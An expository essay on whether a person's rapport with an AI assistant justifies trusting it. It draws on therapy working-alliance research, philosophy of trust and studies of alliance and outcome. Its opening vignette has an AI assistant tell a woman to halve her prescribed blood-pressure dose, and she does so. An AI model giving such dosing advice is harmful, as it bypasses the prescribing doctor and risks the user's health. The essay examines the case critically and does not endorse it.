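# Whether rapport with an AI system is warranted trust or a lever for influence

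## What rapport, trust and influence are, and how they could be linked

Rapport is the ease, warmth and mutual attention that a person feels in an interaction. Psychologists have studied rapport between therapists and clients for decades, and researchers now study it between people and AI systems, often with the same questionnaires. People who feel rapport with an adviser may follow the advice more readily. Whether this is wise depends on how good the adviser is and whether the rapport is related to the adviser's quality.

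Suppose a woman has recently started taking tablets her doctor prescribed for high blood pressure. Most evenings she chats with an AI assistant. She likes it because it is friendly, brings up things she mentioned days ago and asks about her daughter's exams. One evening she writes that the tablets make her dizzy. The assistant suggests halving the dose until her next appointment, and she does.

Her liking for the assistant grew out of the tone of its replies and their attention to her life, neither of which has any obvious connection with sound advice on medicines. Her liking would be some reason to believe the advice if assistants that people like also tend to give better advice on medicines. It would be a stronger reason if she liked this one because its earlier advice had turned out well, since she would then have liked a worse assistant less. Even if her liking is no reason to believe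 the advice, it may have done her some good, because it got her to mention the dizziness, which she had not told her doctor about.

### Rapport and the working alliance

In *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990) divide rapport into mutual attentiveness, positivity and coordination. One can occur without another. Teenage boys squaring up to each other are attentive but not friendly, and strangers on a busy crosswalk coordinate their steps while barely noticing one another. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal proposed that positivity matters more in early meetings and coordination matters more later, once people have learned each other's ways. Their account is about two people who both feel something. With an AI system, a questionnaire can measure only the person's side, so rapport here means what the person reports.

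A working alliance involves more than rapport. *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (Bordin, 1979) extends an idea from psychoanalysis to every kind of therapy. It defines an alliance as agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and a bond. The goal might be to change a lifelong pattern of feeling or a single habit. The task might be to say whatever comes to mind, or to keep a daily tally of the times one stood up for oneself. The bond is the emotional part, made up of liking, feeling understood and feeling cared for. Bordin thought that bonds differ in kind as well as strength, so a therapist who hands over a form to fill in builds a different kind of bond from one who shares personal feelings. He also expected the idea to apply wherever someone seeks change from a "change agent", such as a teacher, which gives some support for applying it to software.

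Agreement in this sense is different from obedience. *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture* (Zilcha-Mano and Muran, 2024) notes that Bordin put more weight on mutuality than earlier writers had, and less on the patient's adherence to the therapist's agenda. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with an excerpt from a fifth session. The client calls the therapist the expert and trusts the therapist to show the best way out of recent worries. The therapist welcomes the trust but replies that they need a common understanding of how to proceed. Only after this does the client reveal that the agreed task, a thought diary, seems silly and is hard work. The woman with the tablets has a bond with her assistant, but they have not agreed on a goal or a task. What she did with the dose looks more like the client's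 initial deference than agreement.

The usual measure is the Working Alliance Inventory. Its original form has 36 statements, twelve each on goals, tasks and the bond, which clients rate from 1 (never) to 7 (always), according to the rehabilitation hospital Shirley Ryan AbilityLab. A short revised form has twelve statements, four for each part. The version in *WAI-SR (53) MH TEST/SURVEY SPEC (601.712)*, a file from the open-source health-record project WorldVistA, uses a five-point scale from "seldom" to "always". Clients rate how often they feel that they and the therapist agree about what matters to work on (goals) and that the work is giving them new ways to see the problem (tasks). The bond statements are about feeling liked, appreciated and respected, and cared for even after doing something the therapist disapproves of.

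All twelve statements concern the client's own experience. Even the one about whether the method is right records only the client's belief that it is. A skilled therapist and an unskilled one would get the same score if their clients felt the same. The score correlates modestly with how well treatment turns out, but it is poor evidence of a therapist's skill. CCMH's *Working Alliance Inventory* page, from a network of university counselling centres, states that the short form has no universal cutoff scores and may not be used to evaluate a clinician's performance.

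Horvath, who developed the inventory, and Marx count mutual trust as part of the bond. A strong bond therefore consists partly of existing trust, and citing it as a separate reason to trust would count that trust twice.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier separates trusting people from relying on them. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his regular walk. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits and not on his goodwill. Trust, in her first approximation, is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". People can keep relying on those they no longer trust, as when they go on buying from the local shop after a poisoning scare because they have to eat. In the same way, someone with nobody else to ask at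 midnight may act on an AI assistant's reply while doubting it. Trust is the attitude of expecting trustworthiness and accepting the risk of being wrong, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system says.

Trust also involves a feeling. Baier's later lectures, *Trust*, compare this feeling to the difference between a safe neighbourhood and a tense one, and add that trust includes a belief in the other's goodwill and competence. People easily mistake rapport for trust, perhaps because the feeling can be present when the belief has little support.

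Philosophers disagree more about what makes someone trustworthy. Baier's answer is goodwill, which is hard to apply to an AI system because nobody has settled whether such a system has a will at all. Russell Hardin's answer is self-interest. On his "encapsulated interest" account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes it, trustworthy people want the relationship to continue, so they take the other person's interests into their own. The entry's counterexample is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to have them around to daydream about. He looks after their other interests but ignores their interest in not being seen that way, because they wouldn't notice. A company that earns money as long as people keep chatting could be in much the same position.

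Onora O'Neill, in the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, looks for competence, honesty and reliability instead. She has friends who are competent and honest, but she wouldn't ask them to post a letter because they forget. She puts trustworthiness first and treats trust as the response to it. Her account suits AI systems better, because an evaluator can test for accuracy and honesty without a theory of machine minds. But a competent and truthful system could still steer people toward what makes its owner money, so the definition also needs something from Baier and Hardin. A trustworthy system is therefore competent and honest, and acts in the person's interest, in the matter at hand. That last qualification is needed because an assistant may deserve trust as evening company but not for advice on medication doses.

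### When trust is warranted

"Warranted" has several meanings in this literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes trust that is justified, for example by good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded because the trusted party really is trustworthy. A careful buyer fooled by a skilled forger has trust that is justified but not well-grounded. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) divides both trust and distrust into warranted and unwarranted, and argues that designers should aim to avoid both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust rather than simply raise trust.

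Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) give a stricter, causal definition in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. Trust in a system is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model's predictions because the interface is polished. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but this user would go on trusting the predictions if someone quietly made the model worse. The trust is therefore unwarranted even while the model is good.

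If halving the dose of her tablets was correct and the dizziness went away, the woman's trust was fine judged by the result. On the causal definition, trust is warranted if it exists because the system is trustworthy and would fall if the system were not. Whether her trust was warranted therefore depends on whether she would have trusted a worse assistant less, which she cannot tell from one good evening. Jacovi and colleagues add that the "contract", meaning what exactly the person trusts the system to do, has to be explicit. Otherwise, a test could show that her trust responds to the quality of the conversation without showing that it does not respond to the quality of the medical advice.

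Rational persuasion influences a person by offering reasons they can weigh and reject, while manipulation works on feelings or blind spots and would fail if the person saw how it worked. Baier suggests a similar condition for proper trust, that it "survives consciousness, by both parties". By that standard, a friendly tone is not manipulative in itself, but it becomes so when it replaces reasons and depends on the person not noticing.

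### From cues to outcomes

Cues in what a system writes, such as friendliness or a remembered detail, create a bond with the user, and that bond makes the user rely more on the system's advice. Whether this reliance leads to good or bad outcomes depends on the quality of the advice.

Trustworthiness always matters at the last link and may also matter at the earlier ones. Trustworthy systems might give off different cues from untrustworthy ones, people might like a system more as its advice proves right, or they might check each piece of advice however much they like its source. If none of this happens, people find out that a system is untrustworthy only after it has caused harm.

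There are three ways to read the bond in the middle of the chain. The first is as evidence that the system is trustworthy. If so, people should bond most with the more accurate and honest systems, and a bond should weaken when a system gets worse, at least after people have had some experience with it.

Another reading is that the bond is a lever that raises reliance whether or not the system deserves it. If so, making a system friendlier without making it more accurate should lead users to agree more often with both its right answers and its wrong ones. In an invented example, a system is right on 80 questions out of 100, and a user follows 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Added warmth raises both figures by 20 points, so the user now acts on 64 right answers instead of 48, and on 12 wrong ones instead of 8. The user's discrimination, the gap between how often a person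 follows the system when it is right and when it is wrong, is still 20 points. But the user's persuadability, the readiness to move toward the system's position whether or not it is correct, has risen. This user may well be better off, but only because the system is usually right, and the same warmth would have increased agreement just as much if the system were right half the time.

On the remaining reading, the bond is useful but isn't evidence of anything. People who feel at ease disclose more and persist longer, and some kinds of help depend on both. Montoya and Porter (2025), in *An Interdisciplinary Investigation Into the Behaviors That Build (and Express) Interpersonal Trust*, collect findings that patients who lack trust in their doctors share less information and are more likely to abandon treatment. In negotiation research, people in a conflict cooperate better when they meet face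 to face, and Drolet and Morris credit rapport for this. If this reading is right, a bond should improve outcomes when the work is long or depends on what the person reveals, and do little for someone who only wants to look up a fact.

All three readings can be true at once. The woman's liking for her assistant may have led her to mention the dizziness and also kept her from questioning the dose when she should have. It might even have been weak evidence of the assistant's quality. Studies need to measure how much of each is present in a given system and use. Finding only that people who feel a stronger bond rely on the system more, or do better, cannot settle that, because the finding is consistent with all three readings.

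### When warmth is a reason to trust

The evidence reading stands or falls with cue validity, which is how well a cue separates reliable sources from unreliable ones. Warmth is a reason to trust only where warm sources are in fact more reliable. Bayes' rule gives the size of the reason:

odds of reliable, given warm = prior odds of reliable × (share of reliable sources that are warm ÷ share of unreliable sources that are warm)

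Suppose 60% of sources are reliable. If 80% of reliable sources and 40% of unreliable ones are warm, meeting a warm source should raise one's confidence that it is reliable from 60% to 75%. If both kinds are equally likely to be warm, confidence should stay at 60%. If 60% of reliable sources and 90% of unreliable ones are warm, confidence should drop to 50%.

Professions with different aims teach many of the same cues for building trust. Montoya and Porter reviewed 86 American textbooks that teach trust-building behaviour in eight fields, including medicine, therapy, sales and courtroom law. The books drew on largely separate sources but gave much the same advice, such as to make eye contact, smile and keep an appropriate distance. Smiling was recommended more often in sales books (64%) than in medical ones (20%), but eye contact came up in 6 of 8 clinical books and 9 of 11 law books. Montoya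 and Porter describe the ultimate purpose as compliance, such as a patient exercising or a juror voting as the lawyer wants. Their study counted recommendations and did not measure how professionals behave or how well the cues work. Still, if therapists and salespeople learn the same cues, those cues will not help a client tell good advice from a sales pitch.

A cue stays valid only while it is hard for unreliable sources to produce. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal noted that people can show interest and warmth they do not feel, and that the other person may still feel rapport. They thought coordination was harder to fake, since it depends on really taking the other's point of view. A language model can produce friendly wording as easily as curt wording. If warm assistants turn out to be more reliable, there must be another reason, perhaps that some developers take care over both tone and accuracy.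 Warmth would then be a valid cue in the same way as the polished interface, and it would fail in the same way. If the company behind the woman's assistant cut its spending on medical accuracy but left the tone alone, she would like the assistant just as much.

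## How an alliance forms between client and therapist

Part of a client's alliance score reflects expectations formed before meeting the therapist. In *The associations among improvement and alliance expectations, alliance during treatment* (2014), Barber, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues gave depressed patients two alliance questionnaires before their first appointment, one of them a short form of the Working Alliance Inventory. The patients had no therapist to rate yet, so the researchers added a line to the instructions asking them to think about how they expected treatment to be. Patients who expected a good alliance tended to report one later, but their expectations did not predict how much their depression improved.

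A hopeful client may be easier to work with, so the expectation may help create a good relationship. Some people may also rate any helper highly, real or imagined, and so give high ratings both times. Either explanation could account for the correlation.

### First impressions

People report an alliance after very little contact. Bauermann and Rief (2026), in *Photorealistic avatars can help to improve treatment outcome expectations*, asked 484 healthy adults to imagine that they were depressed and attending online therapy. Some then watched a video, just over a minute long, of a therapist expressing sympathy. Afterwards they filled in the twelve-statement inventory, which covers, among other things, whether client and therapist work together to set goals. They could not interact with the therapist and had set no goals with her, but their average score was still about 45 on a scale from 12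 to 60.

Other participants saw a photorealistic avatar of the same therapist. The avatar's gestures repeated and its expressions did not match its speech, and participants gave it 40 or 41 on the inventory. In all the groups, people who expected more from therapy before the video gave higher alliance scores after it. Perhaps they were rating the relationship they expected to have with the therapist. Even then, people can give a respectable score without having collaborated with her.

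Style can also change the alliance score when the words stay the same. Wei, Freeman and Rovira (2023), in *A randomised controlled test of emotional attributes of a virtual coach*, randomly assigned 120 people with a fear of heights to one of four versions of an animated coach in a virtual-reality headset. Every version explained the fear and its treatment from the same script, in about four minutes. A warm facial expression raised alliance by 7.4 points on a scale from 0 to 68, and nodding raised it by 4.4. Nodding also made the treatment seem slightly more credible, but the warm expression had no clear effect on credibility. Part of the rise in alliance may follow almost by definition, since the scale includes a statement that the coach's way of communicating was captivating.

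Seewald and Rief, in *How to Change Negative Outcome Expectations in Psychotherapy*, ran a similar experiment with videos of therapists and patients, varying the therapist's warmth and competence while keeping the information constant. Viewers were most comfortable with the alliance when the therapist was high in both, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Patients Believe in Psychotherapy More When Practitioners Demonstrate Warmth and Competence*. This fits Stanley Strong's older idea that counsellors gain influence by seeming expert, attractive and trustworthy. But the viewers never received treatment, so they could respond only to how competent the therapist looked.

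### Agreeing on goals and tasks

Liking a therapist is only one part of an alliance as Bordin defined it. *Patients' perspective on the therapeutic relationship and session quality*, a study of 700 people in therapy, found that their ratings of the bond were statistically distinct from their ratings of agreement on goals and tasks. The bond might therefore form differently from that agreement, and sooner.

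Zilcha-Mano and Muran describe the rest of the process as negotiation. Client and therapist openly discuss what to work on and how. Less openly, each balances a need for agency (some control over what happens) against a need for communion (closeness to the other person). A client who hides doubts about an exercise to keep the therapist's approval could well rate the alliance higher that week than one who objects.

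Alliance ratings after the first session follow several patterns. In the studies that Barber and colleagues review, early and late scores usually correlate moderately to strongly, and some researchers found that most of the variation arises in the first session. Others found that some clients' scores rose steadily, while other clients' scores stayed level or fell. One team found a group whose scores climbed quickly and then levelled off in the second half of treatment. In four-session treatments, scores started high, dipped and then recovered.

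The patients in Barber and colleagues' trial received talking therapy, an antidepressant or a placebo pill, and all had regular appointments. Alliance grew more in the therapy group than in the placebo group, which suggests that it depends on the sessions as well as on what clients expect at the start. However, the therapy patients also had more appointments, which could explain some of the difference. Only 74 patients filled in a questionnaire near the end, compared with 139 at the start, and those who stayed may have been the ones who were getting on well.

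### What clients notice and what they bring

Clients who report a strong alliance also tend to describe their therapist as empathic and genuine. Nienhuis and colleagues (2018), in *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy*, pooled 53 studies. Alliance correlated at 0.50 with perceived empathy and at 0.59 with perceived genuineness, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no correlation. The figure for genuineness is less certain because it rests on 13 studies, compared with 45 for empathy.

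These correlations are large for psychology, partly because the measures overlap. The bond includes feeling understood, and a client who feels understood will naturally rate the therapist as empathic. Nienhuis and colleagues warn that the ratings overlap considerably when the same person makes both. The studies also measured only how genuine the therapist seemed to the raters.

Clients differ in how easily they form close relationships. Zilcha-Mano and Muran call this the trait-like part of the alliance, and they call changes within one client's treatment the state-like part. Suppose one client's alliance ratings average 5 out of 7 over a course of therapy and another's average 6. The gap between their averages is trait-like. If the first client's rating rises from 4.5 to 5.5 after a conversation that resolves tension with the therapist, that rise is state-like.

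The trait-like part of the alliance comes from lasting characteristics of both the client and the therapist. The state-like part is associated with what happens in treatment, such as the client finding that the therapist responds better than other people have. Zilcha-Mano and Muran think repeated experiences of this kind can gradually improve a client's general ability to form relationships, turning a state into something more like a trait.

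The difference between a client's average alliance score and changes in that score matters when the alliance is used as evidence. A high average may reflect the client more than the therapist. A change within one client cannot come from a disposition that stayed the same, but it could still come from a better mood or a friendlier tone.

### Whether client and therapist agree

If the alliance belongs to the pair, client and therapist should describe it similarly. Van Benthem, Spijkerman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 203 clients aged 13 to 23 and their 61 therapists in *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health*. Each client and therapist filled in the short inventory straight after their first session. Most therapists saw more than one of the clients, so the researchers could separate differences between therapists from differences between clients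 of the same therapist.

Differences between therapists accounted for 0.8% of the variation in clients' ratings of the alliance, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Clients of the same therapist gave ratings hardly more alike than those of clients with different therapists. In the therapists' own ratings, 44% of the variation came from some therapists generally rating their alliances higher than others did.

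Therapists' and clients' ratings also showed almost no reciprocity. Therapists who usually reported strong alliances were no more likely than other therapists to have clients who reported strong ones (correlation −0.01). When a client rated the relationship higher than the therapist's other clients did, the therapist was only slightly more likely to rate that relationship higher too (correlation 0.14, not statistically significant).

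The first session may have been too early to measure alliance, and van Benthem and colleagues acknowledge that a score from it may reflect likeability or readiness for treatment instead. An earlier study of adults, with about as many clients per therapist, did find that when a client rated the alliance unusually highly, the therapist tended to as well. But other research on young clients has also found moderate agreement at best, and often none, so a therapist's sense that things are going well is a poor guide to the client's view.

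### Epistemic trust

Besides liking a therapist, a client has to be willing to learn from one. Peter Fonagy, Elizabeth Allison and colleagues call this epistemic trust, the readiness to treat what someone says as true, relevant to oneself and useful in other situations. *Development and validation of a self-report measure of epistemic trust* (Campbell, Tanzer and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea partly to experiments with infants. Babies of 14 to 16 months were more likely to copy an adult's action if the adult had first signalled that the message was meant for them.

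On this theory, feeling understood has a similar effect later in life, and abuse or neglect in childhood can disrupt it. Some people develop epistemic mistrust and treat every source as unreliable or ill-intentioned. Others develop epistemic credulity and accept what they hear without judging the source. Ideally, people stay open but vigilant enough to notice who is ignorant or dishonest.

Campbell and colleagues' questionnaire has fifteen statements, five each for trust, mistrust and credulity, rated from 1 to 7. One trust statement is about finding information easier to absorb when it comes from someone who knows you well. One mistrust statement is that people who put too much faith in what others tell them are likely to get hurt. One credulity statement is about being easily persuaded out of an earlier belief when talking to different people.

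Campbell and colleagues measured trust, mistrust and credulity in two samples of British adults, 500 and 705 people. Trust and credulity were unrelated, so credulity does not seem to be just an excess of trust. More mistrustful people also tended to be more credulous, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.47 in the two halves of the smaller sample.

Scores also varied with attachment style, a person's lasting way of relating to those close to them. People who worried about abandonment scored higher on both mistrust (0.40) and credulity (0.32). People who avoided closeness scored higher on mistrust (0.45) and lower on trust (−0.39). The same dispositions may affect the alliance, since Barber and colleagues review research that links early alliance to clients' attachment patterns. Trust did not protect people with difficult childhoods from mental health symptoms, contrary to Campbell and colleagues'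 prediction.

More trusting people were also no better than others at telling real news from fake. Tanzer, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy*, showed real and fake headlines to British samples of 705 and 502 adults and measured how well they told the two apart. This is close to discrimination as defined earlier, but with headlines instead of advice. More credulous people did worse in both studies, though credulity accounted for only about 2% of the variation (correlations of about −0.15).

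That result makes sense given the content of the trust statements. If people prefer information from those who know them well, a confidence trickster who has done some research on them also benefits.

The questionnaire has serious problems. Schwarzer, Behringer and colleagues (2026), in *Replicability or revision*, gave the German version to 567 students, most of them women, and found that none of the versions they tested fitted the answers acceptably. Mistrust and credulity were hard to separate, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.71 depending on the version. Schwarzer and colleagues also doubt that people can report these stances accurately, since much of the judging may be unconscious and a credulous person, for instance, may not realise that they are credulous.

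*Can we trust this short scale* (Riedl, Delamain and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper whose co-authors include Campbell and Fonagy, concedes much of this. It notes that the trust scale has been the weakest predictor in every available study, and that some researchers want to drop it. A revised English questionnaire performs better, but in the six-statement version that Riedl and colleagues drew from it, the mistrust scale still falls just short of the usual standard of reliability. For now, the findings on credulity are more useful than those on trust, and none of these scores is precise enough to show how far a particular client's trust is deserved.

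### How much of the alliance comes from the therapist

If a bond is evidence of trustworthiness, better therapists should get higher alliance scores. Differences between therapists accounted for 0.8% of the variation in clients' ratings in van Benthem and colleagues' study of young clients, and for less than 9% in the earlier studies they compare. Those differences include charm and good looks, so skill and honesty can account for only part of each percentage.

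The therapists' share may also be low because they were all professionals. If they were about equally competent, competence could not explain why their scores differed. The estimate for the young clients is rough, since each therapist had only 3.3 of them on average. A therapist may also suit one client better than another, which would count toward the individual relationship rather than the therapist's share. Even small differences between therapists might affect how well clients do.

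Nobody knows how the remaining 90% or more divides between the client's disposition and the particular relationship. To find out, researchers would need each client to rate several therapists. Van Benthem and colleagues suggest that clients may have rating habits as strong as those of therapists. If so, habit would account for about 44% of the variation in clients' scores and the relationship for about 55%. This split is a guess, and the 55% would also include first impressions and random error.

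The experiments with videos and animated coaches give clearer evidence of cause, and they show that style alone can raise the score, but they did not vary how good the helper was. Lagerberg, Boswell and colleagues (2024), in *Does Practice Make Perfect*, came closer to doing so by trying to improve the therapists. They randomly assigned 37 Swedish therapists to a waiting list or to eight weekly online workshops to practise skills such as responding to a client who doubts the treatment. Clients' ratings did not improve with training. If anything, they fell in the trained group and rose in the waiting group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

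The trial was small, with 120 ratings before the course and 64 after it. Because clients answered anonymously, Lagerberg and colleagues could not follow the same people over time. The therapists may also have learned too little in eight weeks for anyone to notice. Lagerberg and colleagues describe an earlier study in which seven doctoral students received similar training. The students rated their alliances more highly afterwards, but their clients' ratings did not change significantly.

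## What the alliance predicts, and whether it causes improvement

Alliance ratings depend only a little on which therapist a client has, but they predict how well treatment turns out. A 2018 meta-analysis by Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 independent samples covering more than 30,000 patients, from studies published between 1978 and 2017. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278 for therapy in person and 0.275 for therapy by internet, email, video or phone. The second figure comes from only 23 samples and 1,178 clients, and the treatments all predate today's chatbots.

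The estimate has barely changed as studies have accumulated. Horvath, Del Re and colleagues (2011), in *Alliance in Individual Psychotherapy*, had already estimated it at 0.275 from 190 samples. Flückiger and colleagues also looked for signs that researchers had left weak results unpublished and found none.

### How strong the link is

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. The square of 0.278 is about 0.08, so differences in alliance account for about 8% of the variation in how well clients do. The rest is associated with other factors, including measurement error.

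Many papers give 5% instead. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) uses that figure for the early alliance. In the 2018 meta-analysis, ratings of the alliance by clients, therapists or observers in the first five sessions had a correlation of 0.22 with outcome, and the square of 0.22 is just under 0.05. Some older papers give 5% for the alliance in general, because a 2002 meta-analysis had put the overall correlation at 0.21. The early figure is better for prediction, because by the last few sessions a client rating the alliance already knows roughly how the treatment has gone.

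Eight per cent sounds like very little. Psychologists sometimes convert a correlation into success rates instead, using what they call a binomial effect size display:

success rate = 50% ± half the correlation

With a correlation of 0.278, 64% of clients with a strong alliance would do well, against 36% of clients with a weak one. The early correlation of 0.22 gives 61% against 39%. These percentages are calculated rather than observed, and they assume that half of all clients succeed and that alliance and outcome are each either good or bad. In reality, both are scores on a scale. If both follow a bell curve, splitting clients at the midpoint of each gives about 59% against 41% for a correlation of 0.278. That difference is still worth having, though many clients recover with a weak alliance or fail to recover with a strong one.

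Results also varied a good deal between studies. About 71% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance, though only 2% of the samples showed a negative correlation. The correlation depended on when the alliance was rated, and was 0.30 for ratings made near the end of treatment. It also depended on the problem being treated. It was 0.26 for depression and about 0.3 for post-traumatic stress and borderline personality disorder, but only 0.14 for substance use and 0.15 for eating disorders. The kind of therapy made no significant difference, and randomised trials gave almost the same figure as other studies.

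Some of the variation probably comes from the questionnaires. Researchers used 39 of them, and even the best-established ones share less than half their variance. A study of "the alliance" may therefore be measuring mostly warmth or mostly agreement about the work.

### Early improvement as the cause

A client who sleeps better after two sessions may well think more highly of the therapist. If that happens often, the alliance is partly a result of recovery. The higher correlation late in treatment fits this explanation, although any two things tend to correlate more when researchers measure them close together in time.

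To find out which comes first, Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues obtained session-by-session data on 5,350 patients from 17 studies in nine countries. They looked at the first seven sessions and compared each patient only with that patient's own average. In simplified form, their model was:

symptoms at next session = a × alliance now + b × symptoms now + error

The number *a* measures the link between this week's alliance and next week's symptoms, controlling for this week's symptoms. Its value was −0.065, so when patients rated a session's alliance one standard deviation above their own usual level, their symptoms at the next session were 0.065 of a standard deviation lower. In the other direction, when patients arrived with symptoms one standard deviation worse than usual, they rated the alliance 0.148 lower at the end of that session.

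So the alliance and symptoms seem to affect each other, which Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues describe as an upward spiral. The effect of symptoms on the alliance looks more than twice as large as the reverse effect, but the comparison is unfair because patients rated their symptoms about 50 minutes before the alliance, and then usually waited a week before rating their symptoms again. In an earlier study of panic disorder that they describe, the alliance rose during sessions and fell back between them, so the time at which patients rate it can affect the rating.

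A higher alliance rating can precede improvement without causing it. Patients rated their symptoms before the session and the alliance after it, so the model cannot separate the effect of a good relationship from the effect of whatever else went well in the session. For example, if the therapist taught a useful breathing exercise, the exercise might lead the patient both to rate the alliance higher that day and to feel less anxious the next week.

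### Clients who would have done well anyway

People who have milder problems or get along better with others may both bond and recover more easily. Comparing each patient with themselves over time removes much of this confounding by setting aside the trait-like part of the alliance, but the remaining effects are small and concern only the first few weeks.

The other approach is to adjust statistically for clients' characteristics. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) collected 60 samples with 6,061 participants in which researchers reported the correlation along with possible confounders. Some researchers adjusted for clients' characteristics at the start, some for what happened in treatment, such as how competently the therapist delivered it, and some for both. The correlation stayed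 between 0.23 and 0.31 with or without these adjustments.

That makes initial severity an unlikely explanation for most of the link. Adjusting for events in treatment is a strict test, because a good alliance may work by getting clients to do what the treatment requires, and the adjustment would then remove part of the effect under study. But researchers can adjust only for what they measured, and they may not have measured clients' hope.

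Coyne, Constantino and colleagues (2021), in *Therapist-Level Moderation of Within- and Between-Therapist Process–Outcome Associations*, measured clients' optimism about treatment and their alliance with the therapist. The study followed 212 adults treated by 42 therapists in community clinics in Cleveland. Among clients of the same therapist, those who were more optimistic improved more, but those with a stronger alliance did not. Optimistic clients also tend to rate a therapist highly from the beginning, as the experiments on first impressions showed. Some of the improvement that researchers credit to the alliance may therefore be due to optimism.

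### One person filling in both forms

In much of this research, the client rates both the alliance and the outcome. A client who rates generously or wants to please will report a good relationship and a good recovery, so the two ratings will correlate even if neither is accurate.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the correlation is nearly as strong when someone else does the rating. In the 2018 meta-analysis it was 0.25 when clients rated the alliance and 0.22 when outside observers did. It was 0.25 when clients rated the outcome, 0.22 when independent observers did, and 0.23 for sources such as dropout, days of sobriety and readmission to hospital. The correlation was highest, at 0.29, when therapists rated the outcome, perhaps because they too want to believe that clients they get on with are recovering.

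These averages are an imperfect test, since an observer who watches a client cheer up over several sessions may give the relationship some of the credit. *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Strappini, Socci and colleagues, 2022) offers a stricter comparison. It pooled five studies of treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) in which patients rated the alliance and independent evaluators assessed the symptoms. Patients with stronger alliances ended up with fewer symptoms, but the correlation was only about 0.16. Using one rater for both measures therefore probably inflates the link, though other differences between OCD treatment and other therapy may also explain the weaker correlation.

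### Therapists with high ratings and clients with high ratings

An overall correlation between alliance and outcome mixes two comparisons. Therapists whose clients report stronger alliances might get better results than other therapists. Or, among clients of the same therapist, those who report a stronger alliance might do better than the rest. Only the first pattern would make the alliance a sign of the therapist's quality.

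Baldwin, Wampold and Imel (2007), in *Untangling the Alliance–Outcome Correlation*, separated therapists' contributions to the correlation from clients', using data on 331 clients and 80 therapists at American university counselling centres. Clients filled in the Working Alliance Inventory before their fourth session and a distress questionnaire, scored from 0 to 180, at the start and end of therapy. The overall correlation between alliance and outcome, adjusted for initial distress, was 0.21, similar to earlier findings.

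In that study, nearly all of the link between alliance and outcome came from differences between therapists. Clients whose therapist's average alliance was one standard deviation above the norm finished 5.8 points less distressed than clients of an average therapist. Among clients of the same therapist, the link was weak and not statistically significant. Other clients' ratings of a therapist therefore predicted a client's outcome better than the client's own rating did. Two clients who gave identical ratings could expect to finish 4.4 points apart if their therapists' averages differed by one standard deviation.

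Baldwin and colleagues also saw this as evidence that early improvement does not explain the link between alliance and outcome. If clients rated the alliance highly merely because they were already feeling better, then among clients of the same therapist, those who had improved most should have given higher ratings and had better results. The study found no clear pattern of this kind. The argument is good but not conclusive, because the margin of error allows for a modest link between ratings and results within a therapist's caseload. Each therapist's average was also based on only about four clients, and the centres did not assign clients at random, so some therapists may have had easier clients.

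Later studies have had mixed results. Coyne and colleagues counted eight earlier studies. Three found a link both between therapists and among clients of the same therapist, three (including Baldwin and colleagues') found one only between therapists, and two found one only among clients of the same therapist. Coyne and colleagues' own study in Cleveland also found a link only between therapists.

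Van Benthem and colleagues found the reverse in 2025. In their sample of young people, each extra point on a client's own alliance rating was associated with about 10% higher odds of a good outcome, while a therapist's general popularity with clients did not predict outcomes. Therapists differed little in popularity in that sample, so popularity had little chance of predicting outcomes. For 33 of the 203 clients, the outcome was the therapist's own estimate.

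In *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) looked for therapists' contribution indirectly, using 827 correlations between alliance and outcome from 152 samples. They divided the number of patients in each study by the number of therapists, because therapists have more room to differ in a study with many therapists and few patients each than in one where two therapists treat everyone. This ratio helped predict the size of the correlation even after they controlled for the rater, the questionnaire and the study design. Therapists therefore probably contribute to the correlation, but the studies disagree too much to say how much they contribute compared with individual clients.

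A substantial alliance is some evidence of a therapist's quality, mainly for someone who can see the therapist's average rating. A clinic can collect ratings from everyone the therapist has treated, but a client has only their own, which also reflects their temperament, their hopes and how their week has gone.

### When the work matters more than the bond

In exposure therapy for OCD, a patient who fears contamination might touch a door handle and then not wash. Because the treatment is unpleasant and centres on a specific task, it is a useful case for studying what the alliance adds.

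Strappini and colleagues reviewed 13 studies with 897 patients, all of which used some form of exposure. Agreement on goals and tasks correlated with improvement at about 0.20. The bond on its own correlated at about 0.14, which was not statistically significant. The evidence is therefore firmer for agreement than for the bond, but it doesn't show that liking the therapist is useless, because the estimate for the bond is not much lower and rests on four studies with inconsistent results.

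In three of the studies, the alliance predicted improvement only through adherence to the exposure exercises. Patients with a stronger alliance did more of the exercises and recovered for that reason. Two of the three studies used the same patients, so these are not three independent findings. The result fits the view that a bond helps people persist without being evidence of anything.

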